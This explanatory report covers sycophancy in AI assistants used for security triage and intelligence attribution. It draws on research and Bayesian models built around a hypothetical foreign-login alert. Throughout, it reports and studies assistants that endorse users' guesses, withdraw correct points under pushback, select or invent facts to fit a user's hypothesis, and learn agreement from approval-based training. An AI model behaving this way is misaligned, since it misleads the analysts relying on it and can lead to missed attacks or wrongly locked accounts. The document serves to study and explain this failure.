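# Sycophantic AI assistants in security operations and intelligence analysis

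## Analysts, AI assistants and the problem of agreement

Security analysts and intelligence analysts both reconstruct events from incomplete evidence. A security analyst might decide whether a strange login came from an attacker or a travelling employee, while an intelligence analyst might decide which group broke into a network and how sure to be about it. Some now use an AI assistant, a program built on a large language model that can summarise logs, answer questions about a case and draft the write-up.

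AI assistants tend to shift their answers towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. Researchers call this sycophancy. It matters in security and intelligence work because analysts usually start with a guess. If an analyst shares that guess with an assistant, and the assistant agrees and gives reasons, the analyst may count the reply as independent support.

### A login from an unexpected country

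A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and investigates alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes analysts working in tiers. Junior Tier 1 analysts do the triage, which is the first decision about whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders. Analysts struggle to pick out the real alerts because so many arrive and so many are false.

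In a hypothetical case, an employee who normally works in Leeds signs in to the company's email from Portugal. Nobody at the company has signed in from there before, so the monitoring software raises an alert. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, a guide to one such product, sets out the checks and remedies.

A Tier 1 analyst opens the alert and guesses that the user is on holiday. The analyst already has a hypothesis, and might immediately ask the assistant whether this looks like ordinary travel.

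The analyst then gathers the facts. Microsoft suggests comparing the operating system, browser and network address with those of the employee's known devices, and reviewing what the account did. The apparent location may also be wrong if the employee uses a VPN, a service that routes a connection through somewhere else. What the analyst looks up depends partly on their hypothesis. A request for "anything that shows he is travelling" may return different facts from a request for everything odd about the session.

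The most direct check is to contact the employee or his manager. A busy analyst may skip it if the assistant's summary already reads like an answer.

Finally, the analyst records a verdict. Microsoft's options are true positive (confirmed malicious activity), benign true positive (suspicious but harmless) and false positive. If an intruder used the account, Microsoft recommends suspending it and resetting the password. If the employee really is in Portugal, the analyst dismisses the alert and changes the rule to exclude him. If that dismissal is wrong, the exclusion also suppresses later alerts of the same kind. The assistant may also draft the closing note, from an instruction that already includes the analyst's conclusion.

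### Who carried out an intrusion

Attribution, or deciding who was behind an intrusion, takes longer and ends in a written document. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the usual order. Investigators start with the event, examining the attackers' techniques, their malware and what it did. They then look for the infrastructure behind it, such as servers that communicated with the malware. They add analysis of the attackers' intent and outside reporting from security firms, think tanks and the press. Finally, they consider competing theories and give an assessment with a confidence level.

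A hypothesis can enter at any of these stages. Malware that resembles a known group's tools suggests that group is responsible, and an analyst might ask an assistant whether the resemblance holds. By the time the analyst considers the servers and the motive, they may be asking how these fit the group rather than whether they do. Skilled attackers set up new infrastructure for each attack and remove records, so the remaining traces often fit several explanations.

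Intelligence analysts produce threat assessments, which are written judgements of who may do or has done what, with a stated likelihood and confidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to US intelligence agencies, distinguishes the two. Likelihood is the probability of the event, expressed in terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to be alert to the influence of existing judgements.

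Cyber attribution has its own confidence scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means investigators see no viable alternative, while moderate confidence means alternatives are possible. An assistant that leaves out another possible suspect could therefore raise an assessment from moderate to high without any new evidence.

SOC staff do a lighter version of the same work, linking activity to a likely adversary for defensive purposes without being certain who did it. MITRE, a US non-profit company, calls this "adversary association" in its handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022).

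### Weighing a guess against the evidence

Confirmation bias means seeking, weighting or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis a person already holds. According to Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a course text on intelligence analysis, the mind settles quickly on a model of the problem, then forces each new fact into the model or discards it, so confidence rises while the chance of being right stays about the same. The text refers to Richards Heuer, the writer on intelligence who devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method of scoring evidence against every hypothesis.

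An analyst needs two quantities to read the login alert fairly. The base rate is how often a hypothesis is true among cases of this type, before the analyst sees the particular evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The analyst combines them by multiplying the odds from the base rate by the likelihood ratio.

In an example with invented numbers, 20 of every 1,000 such alerts are real attacks, a base rate of 2 per cent. The analyst finds that the login came from an unfamiliar device, which is true of 90 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of harmless alerts, a likelihood ratio of 9. That leaves 18 attacks and 98 harmless alerts, so the probability of an attack is 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent. The analyst then finds a bulk download of files, which Microsoft treats as a strong indication of compromise. If half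 of attackers and only 1 per cent of harmless users do this, whatever the device, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the probability rises to about 90 per cent.

Evidence like this, with a likelihood ratio far from 1, is diagnostic, meaning it separates the hypotheses. The correct password has a ratio close to 1, because both the employee and a thief who stole it would have it. Yet "he entered the right password" sounds reassuring in a summary, and an analyst who already believes the holiday explanation could easily count it as support.

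Real base rates vary with the organisation and the detection rule. One practitioner, speaking from personal experience in *Detection from low-cost VPN providers*, a thread on the security company Rapid7's forum, calls almost all alerts about these providers harmless nuisances but warns that suppressing them is risky. Microsoft has reported cutting false positives from its "impossible travel" alert, which compares logins from two distant places, by almost 75 per cent, partly by ignoring failed logins. A cut of that size in the invented example would leave 245 harmless alerts and the 20 attacks, raising the base rate from 2 to about 7.5 per cent.

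Practitioners are uneasy because they can be wrong in two ways. If they miss an attack, the intruder stays in the account and can read and copy what is there. If they raise a false alarm, they lock out someone who needs to work. A Microsoft training page gives the hypothetical example of an executive on a tropical island who cannot approve a client's large last-minute order because the software blocks the unusual location. If M is the harm from a missed attack and F is the harm from a false alarm, escalating is the better choice when the probability of attack exceeds F/(F + M). When M is twenty times F, this threshold is just under 5 per cent. The analyst should then close the alert if the base rate is the only evidence, but escalate it on learning that the device is unfamiliar. An assistant that omits the device, or explains it away as a new phone bought for the trip, leads the analyst to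 close the alert instead.

Analysts can also make the opposite error. If an analyst fears an attack and the assistant agrees, the analyst may suspend accounts that belong to tourists.

### What counts as sycophancy

Agreement alone is not a fault, because the user may be right. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three necessary conditions for sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*: the user gives a cue about a belief or preference, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a caveat or a relevant alternative. Politeness and warmth do not count as sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) frames the issue as whether the model would still agree if the user had taken the opposite view.

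These definitions differ from some others when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, so it never scores endorsing a valid claim as sycophantic. Suppose the employee is in Portugal, and the assistant said so only because the analyst did. The answer is correct but useless as a check, because the assistant would have said the same about a thief. An analyst in the middle of a case does not know which situation applies, so the counterfactual is the more useful standard for this work.

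The behaviour takes four forms that matter to analysts.

The plainest form of sycophancy is endorsing a view the user has stated. For example, an analyst writes "I think this is travel" and the assistant agrees. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of sycophancy and tested five assistants of that time. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

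Giving way under pushback takes longer to appear. The assistant flags the unfamiliar device, the analyst objects, and the assistant withdraws the point without any new evidence. When researchers in the same study replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A model can also resist at first and give way later. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a conversation about whether swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, in which the model corrects the myth, holds out through three rounds of pushback and then accepts it.

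Selecting supporting evidence is harder to catch, because every sentence in the reply may be true. The assistant lists the correct password and the holiday season but leaves out the device. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include omitting relevant concerns in their classification. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, a 2025 review of the field by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, cites work in which retrieval systems favoured documents that matched the query's perspective.

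An assistant can accept a false premise even when the user has stated no opinion. For example, an analyst asks for a closing note "given that he was on the VPN", and the assistant writes one without asking whether he was. Sharma and colleagues tested this with famous poems credited to the wrong poet. Assistants that could name John Donne as the author of "Song" still discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user credited it to her.

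### How training on approval produces it

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant is trained to maximise that model's scores. If raters favour agreement, responses that agree will score higher.

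In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophancy more common. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Under weak optimisation, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. They used public reward models to score 64 responses of each kind for every test question, and agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and rarer on the others.

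In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes helped weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

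People's liking for flattery is probably only part of the reason models learn to be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preference data and found that people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often largest where the user was right. They also found that when a language model wrote grading rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, a result relevant to any assistant that stores information about its analyst. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The users were synthetic and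 the questions were not about security, but a range this wide means that the general claim that AI assistants are sycophantic is a poor guide to any one product.

### Hallucination, automation bias and deference

Hallucination is the production of plausible but incorrect information. An assistant that invents a VPN record for the employee has hallucinated. The invention is also sycophantic if it appears only after the analyst suggests a VPN, but not if it appears whatever the analyst believes. Researchers also try not to count errors caused by ignorance as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance cannot explain a wrong answer after the user's suggestion.

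Automation bias is a person's over-reliance on a machine's output, whoever first proposed the answer. An analyst who accepts an assistant's verdict without checking it shows automation bias even if the assistant reached that verdict unprompted. When the assistant is sycophantic, the verdict the analyst over-relies on is partly his or her own opinion.

An assistant is often right to defer to an analyst who knows more. "I rang his manager and he is in Lisbon" is strong evidence, and an assistant should take it into account. Li and colleagues call changing an answer in response to such evidence appropriate updating. "I reckon it's travel" is weaker evidence, but an experienced analyst's hunch may draw on knowledge of the company that no log contains. How far a model should change its answer in response is "a nuanced question", according to Sharma and colleagues. This accounts for much of the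 difficulty in testing assistants, because a change of answer isn't always a failure when the user has real expertise.

### A dispute about the word

Batzner and colleagues doubt that most research on "sycophancy" in AI models should use the word. In ordinary use, a sycophant flatters insincerely to gain favour, which implies a motive and someone to please. They identified five ways of measuring sycophancy in models, including giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?" and having a second model grade the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They recommend the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for research that has not studied users.

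The objection is weaker if sycophancy is defined by shifts in the model's answer, with no assumption about motive. A paired-prompt test can detect such shifts with no human present, by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the user's stated opinion. Another of their criticisms is harder to answer. A model that drops a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" may simply be unstable, and might drop it after any challenge. Tests on models alone also cannot establish whether an analyst with the login alert open would notice that the assistant was agreeing too readily, or would close the alert because of that agreement.

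## How agreement can raise confidence without adding evidence

An analyst can treat an assistant's reply as evidence, just as she treats an unfamiliar device as evidence. When the assistant agrees with her that a login looks like travel, the strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the assistant agrees with her when she is right divided by how often it agrees when she is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the agreement should not change her confidence.

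### What one reply is worth

Suppose the analyst has looked into the login from Portugal and is 70 per cent sure that it is harmless. (The numbers here are invented.) She asks a colleague, who checks other records without hearing her view and reaches the right verdict 85 per cent of the time. The colleague will agree with her in 85 per cent of cases where she is right and 15 per cent of cases where she is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. If the colleague agrees, her odds of 7 to 3 become roughly 13 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent.

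She could instead tell an AI assistant that she thinks the alert is harmless and ask whether it agrees. This assistant agrees 95 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Of 1,000 alerts like this one, 700 are harmless and 300 are attacks. The assistant agrees with her on 665 of the harmless alerts and 180 of the attacks, so if it agrees, she should be 79 per cent sure that she is right (665 out of 845). If the assistant agreed every time, she should be only 70 per cent sure, the same as before she asked.

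| Who replies | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Her belief after agreement | Her belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent colleague | 85% | 15% | 93% | 29% |
| Agreeable assistant | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Assistant that always agrees | 100% | 100% | 70% | Never happens |

The agreeable assistant's disagreement should change her belief more than any other reply in the table. It disagrees on only 155 of the 1,000 alerts, and 120 of those are attacks.

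A simple model explains the pattern. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) treats a language model as giving its own answer in some replies and copying the user's view in the rest. The agreeable assistant's figures fit a copying rate of 55 per cent and an accuracy of 89 per cent when it gives its own answer. Its own answers are therefore more accurate than the colleague's, but about two-thirds of its agreements are copies. Copied replies never disagree with the user, so a disagreement is as strong evidence as it would be from an assistant that never copied and was right 89 per cent of the time.

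Copying at random makes disagreement rarer but no more informative. If an adviser favours a plan and objects only when the case against it is strong, their objections are rarer than a neutral adviser's and are stronger evidence against the plan. Myers (1998) applied this idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm in a way that neutral advice cannot.

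If the analyst gives the assistant's agreement the weight that the colleague's deserves, she puts the chance of an attack at 7 per cent when it should be 21. Both figures are above the earlier threshold of just under 5 per cent, so she should escalate either way. But if she rephrases the question, gets a second agreement and counts it the same way, her estimate falls to 1.3 per cent and she closes the alert.

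Agreement can be good evidence when the other party has information of their own. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a rule that multiplies the odds two people give. Under this rule, two people who agree can rightly end up more confident than either was before, an effect they call "synergy". The rule needs correcting when the two people share evidence. In one example, friends in Southern California all know that 80 per cent of days there are sunny, so a friend who puts the chance of sun on Saturday at 80 per cent adds no new information. They also point out that a person should not count her own report as further evidence, which is what an analyst does if she grows more confident because an assistant has repeated her guess.

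### Why a careful user can still be misled

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) extends the argument from single verdicts to conversations in which the assistant supplies facts or examples. It models a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She sees initial data, d₀, and forms a degree of belief in each hypothesis h, written p(h | d₀). She then states one hypothesis, s, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it.

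An honest source ignores s and draws the next piece of data, d₁, from whatever process is really at work. A sycophantic source draws d₁ from p(d | s), the data to expect if s were true. The user updates in the same way in both cases:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ (total probability of d₁)

The total probability of d₁ is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

If the source is honest, her belief eventually concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts data from the real process. After n replies, the logarithm of her belief in h equals the logarithm of her starting belief in h plus the sum of log p(dᵢ | h) over the replies, apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. Her starting belief contributes only once, while each reply adds a term to the sum, so the replies eventually outweigh it. If the true hypothesis is among those she considers,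 her belief in it approaches 1.

With a sycophantic source, the average belief stays where it was. To find the average after one reply, multiply each possible updated belief by the chance of getting that reply. The source draws from p(d | s), and the user chooses s in proportion to her belief, so the chance of getting d₁ is the sum of p(d₁ | s) × p(s | d₀) over all the hypotheses she might state. That is the same sum as the total probability of d₁ in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

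average belief in h = sum over d₁ of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step holds because the probabilities p(d₁ | h) add up to 1. The calculation does not use the real process, so the average is the same whatever the truth is.

In the login alert example, suppose a detail from the logs looks reassuring 60 per cent of the time if the login is harmless and 40 per cent of the time if it is an attack. A thousand analysts are each 70 per cent sure that the login is harmless, so 700 suggest travel to the assistant and 300 suggest an attack. The sycophantic assistant chooses details as if each suggestion were correct, so 540 analysts get a reassuring detail and 460 get a worrying one. The reassuring detail raises an analyst's confidence that the login is harmless to 78 per cent, and the worrying one lowers it to 61 per cent. Average confidence stays at 70 per cent. If the login is really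 an attack, an honest source would give 400 analysts a reassuring detail, and average confidence would fall to just under 68 per cent.

Each analyst keeps receiving details that fit the hypothesis she stated, so she grows more confident in it. After enough replies, about 700 analysts are nearly certain that travel explains the login, and 300 are nearly certain that the same login was an attack.

This can happen without confirmation bias, because the analysts' only mistake is to treat the replies as independent evidence about the login when the assistant produced them to fit the guess. An analyst who knew this would see that the reply was equally probable whether or not the login was harmless, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and her confidence would stay at 70 per cent.

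Whether the average stays unchanged also depends on how users choose what to say. Real analysts probably state their leading guess rather than mentioning an attack three times in ten. If all 1,000 suggest travel, the average rises to 71 per cent after one reply and keeps climbing, even if the login is an attack. The effect is therefore milder when users vary their guesses.

Real assistants also pass on real information, unlike a purely sycophantic source. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot still moved people away from their first leanings on average, probably because its advice was informative. Batista and Griffiths found that people who used an ordinary chatbot in a number-rule game became more confident.

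### Users who suspect the assistant

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates long conversations with a chatbot that is sycophantic only some of the time. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, drawn from her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5. On an impartial turn, it reports one of them at random. On a sycophantic turn, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary.

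The user starts at even odds and talks with the chatbot for up to 100 rounds. The study ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. For a user who believed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened when it really was. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of turns were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled her less often, because its inventions did not follow her beliefs.

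Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts reduced the problem without removing it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to present. In the login example, suppose the login is an attack and each fact has a 40 per cent chance of looking reassuring. An assistant choosing between two facts can then find a reassuring one 64 per cent of the time, which is about what the analyst would expect from a harmless login (60 per cent). She gives each reassuring fact a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60/40), so six in a row would raise her confidence that the login is harmless from 70 to 96 per cent, enough to close the alert under the costs assumed earlier.

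If she knew the assistant always chose this way, she would lower the ratio for a reassuring fact to about 1.3. She would also give a worrying fact more weight, since the assistant would report one only if both facts were worrying.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but has to estimate how often it does so as she goes. She went wrong far less often. When between 10 and 50 per cent of turns were sycophantic, she still erred significantly more often than a user with an impartial chatbot. Her error rate fell once more than 60 per cent of turns were sycophantic, because the flattery became easy to detect. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect in the chatbot that selected true facts than in the one that invented facts, probably because selection leaves less statistical evidence.

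If this informed user starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot, she will wrongly reach 99 per cent certainty at most about once in 99 times. This limit applies to her error rate averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. It does not apply to a user who wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial.

There is some evidence of such a loop outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from users with delusions and finds that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits better than one in which the chatbot does not influence the user. These users are an unusual group. Unlike the simulated user, a SOC analyst can also ring the employee's manager, whose answer does not depend on what she told the assistant.

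### When an assistant should move towards the analyst

When the analyst knows something that the logs do not show, the assistant should use Bayes' rule to adjust its confidence by the likelihood ratio of what she has said. If the logs leave the assistant 60 per cent sure that the login is harmless, and the analyst's knowledge of the employee has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of that conclusion, the assistant should become 75 per cent sure. If her view rests only on logs that the assistant has already read, the assistant has little reason to change its estimate.

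Even a justified update by the assistant can mislead her. If she reads the 75 per cent as a view formed without her input and adds her own knowledge to it, she counts that knowledge twice and arrives at 86 per cent.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They asked models how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these answers they calculated what each model should believe after seeing the evidence, and compared this with what it reported. They then added an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. The difference between a model's answers to these two versions shows how much extra weight it gives an opinion because it is the user's.

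The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable. In the main version of the test, adding the user's opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.15 in log-odds and the small Llama 3.2 1B by 1.16. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 54 and 76 per cent. Most of GPT-4o mini's 0.40 shift also appeared when the opinion came from a third party, but almost all of the Llama model's shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

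The user's opinion generally increased a model's error when it had already overreacted to the evidence. When the model had underreacted, the opinion usually happened to push it closer to the right answer. The standard has two limits for security work. It checks a model against its own estimates, so a model with badly mistaken likelihoods can still pass. Also, the opinion of an analyst working on the case may deserve more weight than that of a stranger with a random first name, so some of the extra movement towards the user could be reasonable.

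*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) avoided the second difficulty by using questions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model did not. It also excluded prompts that contained new evidence. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, in log-odds, multiplied by 100. In August 2026, flagship models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. A score of 28 means a user who sounds 90 per cent sure moves an otherwise undecided model to about 65 per cent.

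The scores rose to between 17 and 70 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, even though the researchers kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. Drafting a closing note is a task of this kind. An analyst who found the assistant independent in discussion could therefore be wrong to expect that independence when it writes up her conclusion.

Models may defer to please the user, or because they give too much weight to any claim in front of them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue mainly for the second explanation. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but followed apparently reliable sources far more often than either. They also accepted a source's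 answer more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its reply made little difference.

This makes a low rate of agreement with users hard to interpret. On questions where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less willing to accept a good correction. An analyst who had rung the manager might struggle to persuade Opus 5.

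The same connection appears inside smaller models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two open models. The models then deferred less to users and largely kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained four small open models to resist unsupported pushback. In the clearest case, one model gave way 33 points less often on fact-checking questions after training, but it also corrected errors about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Before any training, all four models were less likely to correct an error when the user presented the evidence as her own claim than when it came as a reference note.

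Shapira, Cheng and Orgad leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise. In a SOC, the analyst's past verdicts could provide part of the answer, because they show how often she says "travel" about logins that turn out to be harmless and how often she says it about those that turn out to be attacks. But if she wrongly closes an alert and nobody looks at it again, her mistake stays in the records as a correct verdict, and an assistant that relied on those records would give too much weight to her hunches.

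## Experiments on people who consult agreeable assistants

Several research groups have given people chatbots that agree with them to different degrees, then measured how the participants' answers and confidence changed. The results conflict. In some experiments, people became more confident in views that were no better supported than before, but in the one with the widest range of decisions, an agreeable chatbot moved people away from their first leanings and made them slightly more accurate.

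### Guessing a rule from a chatbot's examples

Batista and Griffiths tested their model of a sycophantic source on 557 people recruited online. They adapted psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, though 2-4-6 also fits narrower rules such as "going up by two". In each of three rounds, people saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the numbers for the second and third rounds.

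The researchers varied how the chatbot chose those numbers. If someone guessed "going up by two", a chatbot told to confirm guesses might give 8-10-12, while one told to disconfirm them might give 2-8-14. Both sets fit the true rule, but only the second shows that the guess is too narrow. Another group saw random even numbers from a list prepared in advance, and another used the chatbot with no instructions about choosing examples.

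| Examples the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group talked to a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule.

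People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Random examples may have worked better than deliberate counterexamples because they can rule out several wrong rules at once. The counterexample 2-8-14, for instance, rules out "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers in ascending order", which is also wrong.

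The other differences in discovery are less certain. The confirming chatbot did not differ significantly from either the disconfirming or the unmodified one. The unmodified chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. They also concluded that the unmodified and confirming chatbots were equivalent, but for discovery their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's discovery rate.

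The confidence results are stronger. Among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot became 10.5 points more confident on average, and those with the disconfirming chatbot became 15.8 points less confident. Those with the unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident, a small but statistically significant increase that did not differ significantly from the increase with the confirming chatbot.

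In the random group, 16.1 per cent dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. People baffled by the random numbers may have been the ones who left, but this probably doesn't explain the main result. If 16.1 per cent of the random group had left without finding the rule, counting them as failures would lower its discovery rate only to about 25 per cent. If those with no final rating had kept their original confidence, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

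The experiment has a more serious limit for anyone deciding whether to use an assistant: nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot. It shows that an unmodified chatbot was a worse source of examples than a random list, but people working alone might have done worse still. Unlike in Wason's original puzzle, people also could not test their own numbers, so they depended on the chatbot for all new evidence.

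### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people working alone. They recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty, mostly standard problems from economics. Participants might divide money between savings and an investment fund, decide how much to give a stranger, or estimate a tax bill. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot with ordinary instructions, or after talking to one that was also told to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

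The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when that consideration supported the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figures were 77 per cent and 59 points. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, and about a third did so more than the ordinary chatbot.

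The main outcome was the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly the same distance towards the other. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy therefore removed most of the narrowing that advice produced, but it did not push people further apart than they were without a chatbot.

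Moving towards the middle is not always an improvement, but the ordinary chatbot reduced the size of people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on the seven of the thirty tasks that had a correct answer. In one of the seven, people had to revise a probability after seeing new evidence, as an analyst does when reading an alert.

People also became more certain after talking to the ordinary chatbot, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. Some of that increase was justified because their answers had improved. With the more sycophantic chatbot, certainty rose more and errors fell less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

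Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The chatbot instead brought people closer together, and only 10 per cent of the experts had predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one that occurred.

The result needs some adjustment for triage, where the choice is to close or escalate. Three of the thirty tasks also had only two options. In these tasks, if a few people on each side change their minds at random, the two groups' averages move closer together even though nobody has learned anything. Using people's stated certainty instead of their choices for those three tasks reduced the overall narrowing from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

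### Political opinions and personal disputes

Two other sets of experiments found that agreement strengthened people's convictions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, some with one that challenged them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

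The affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot did not push people further towards their leanings.

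Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied disputes between people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns.

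After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a difference of 25 per cent. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. In the live experiment and one of the imagined ones, people rated its competence 6 to 8 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. A SOC that chooses its assistant by asking analysts which one they trust could therefore choose the more sycophantic one.

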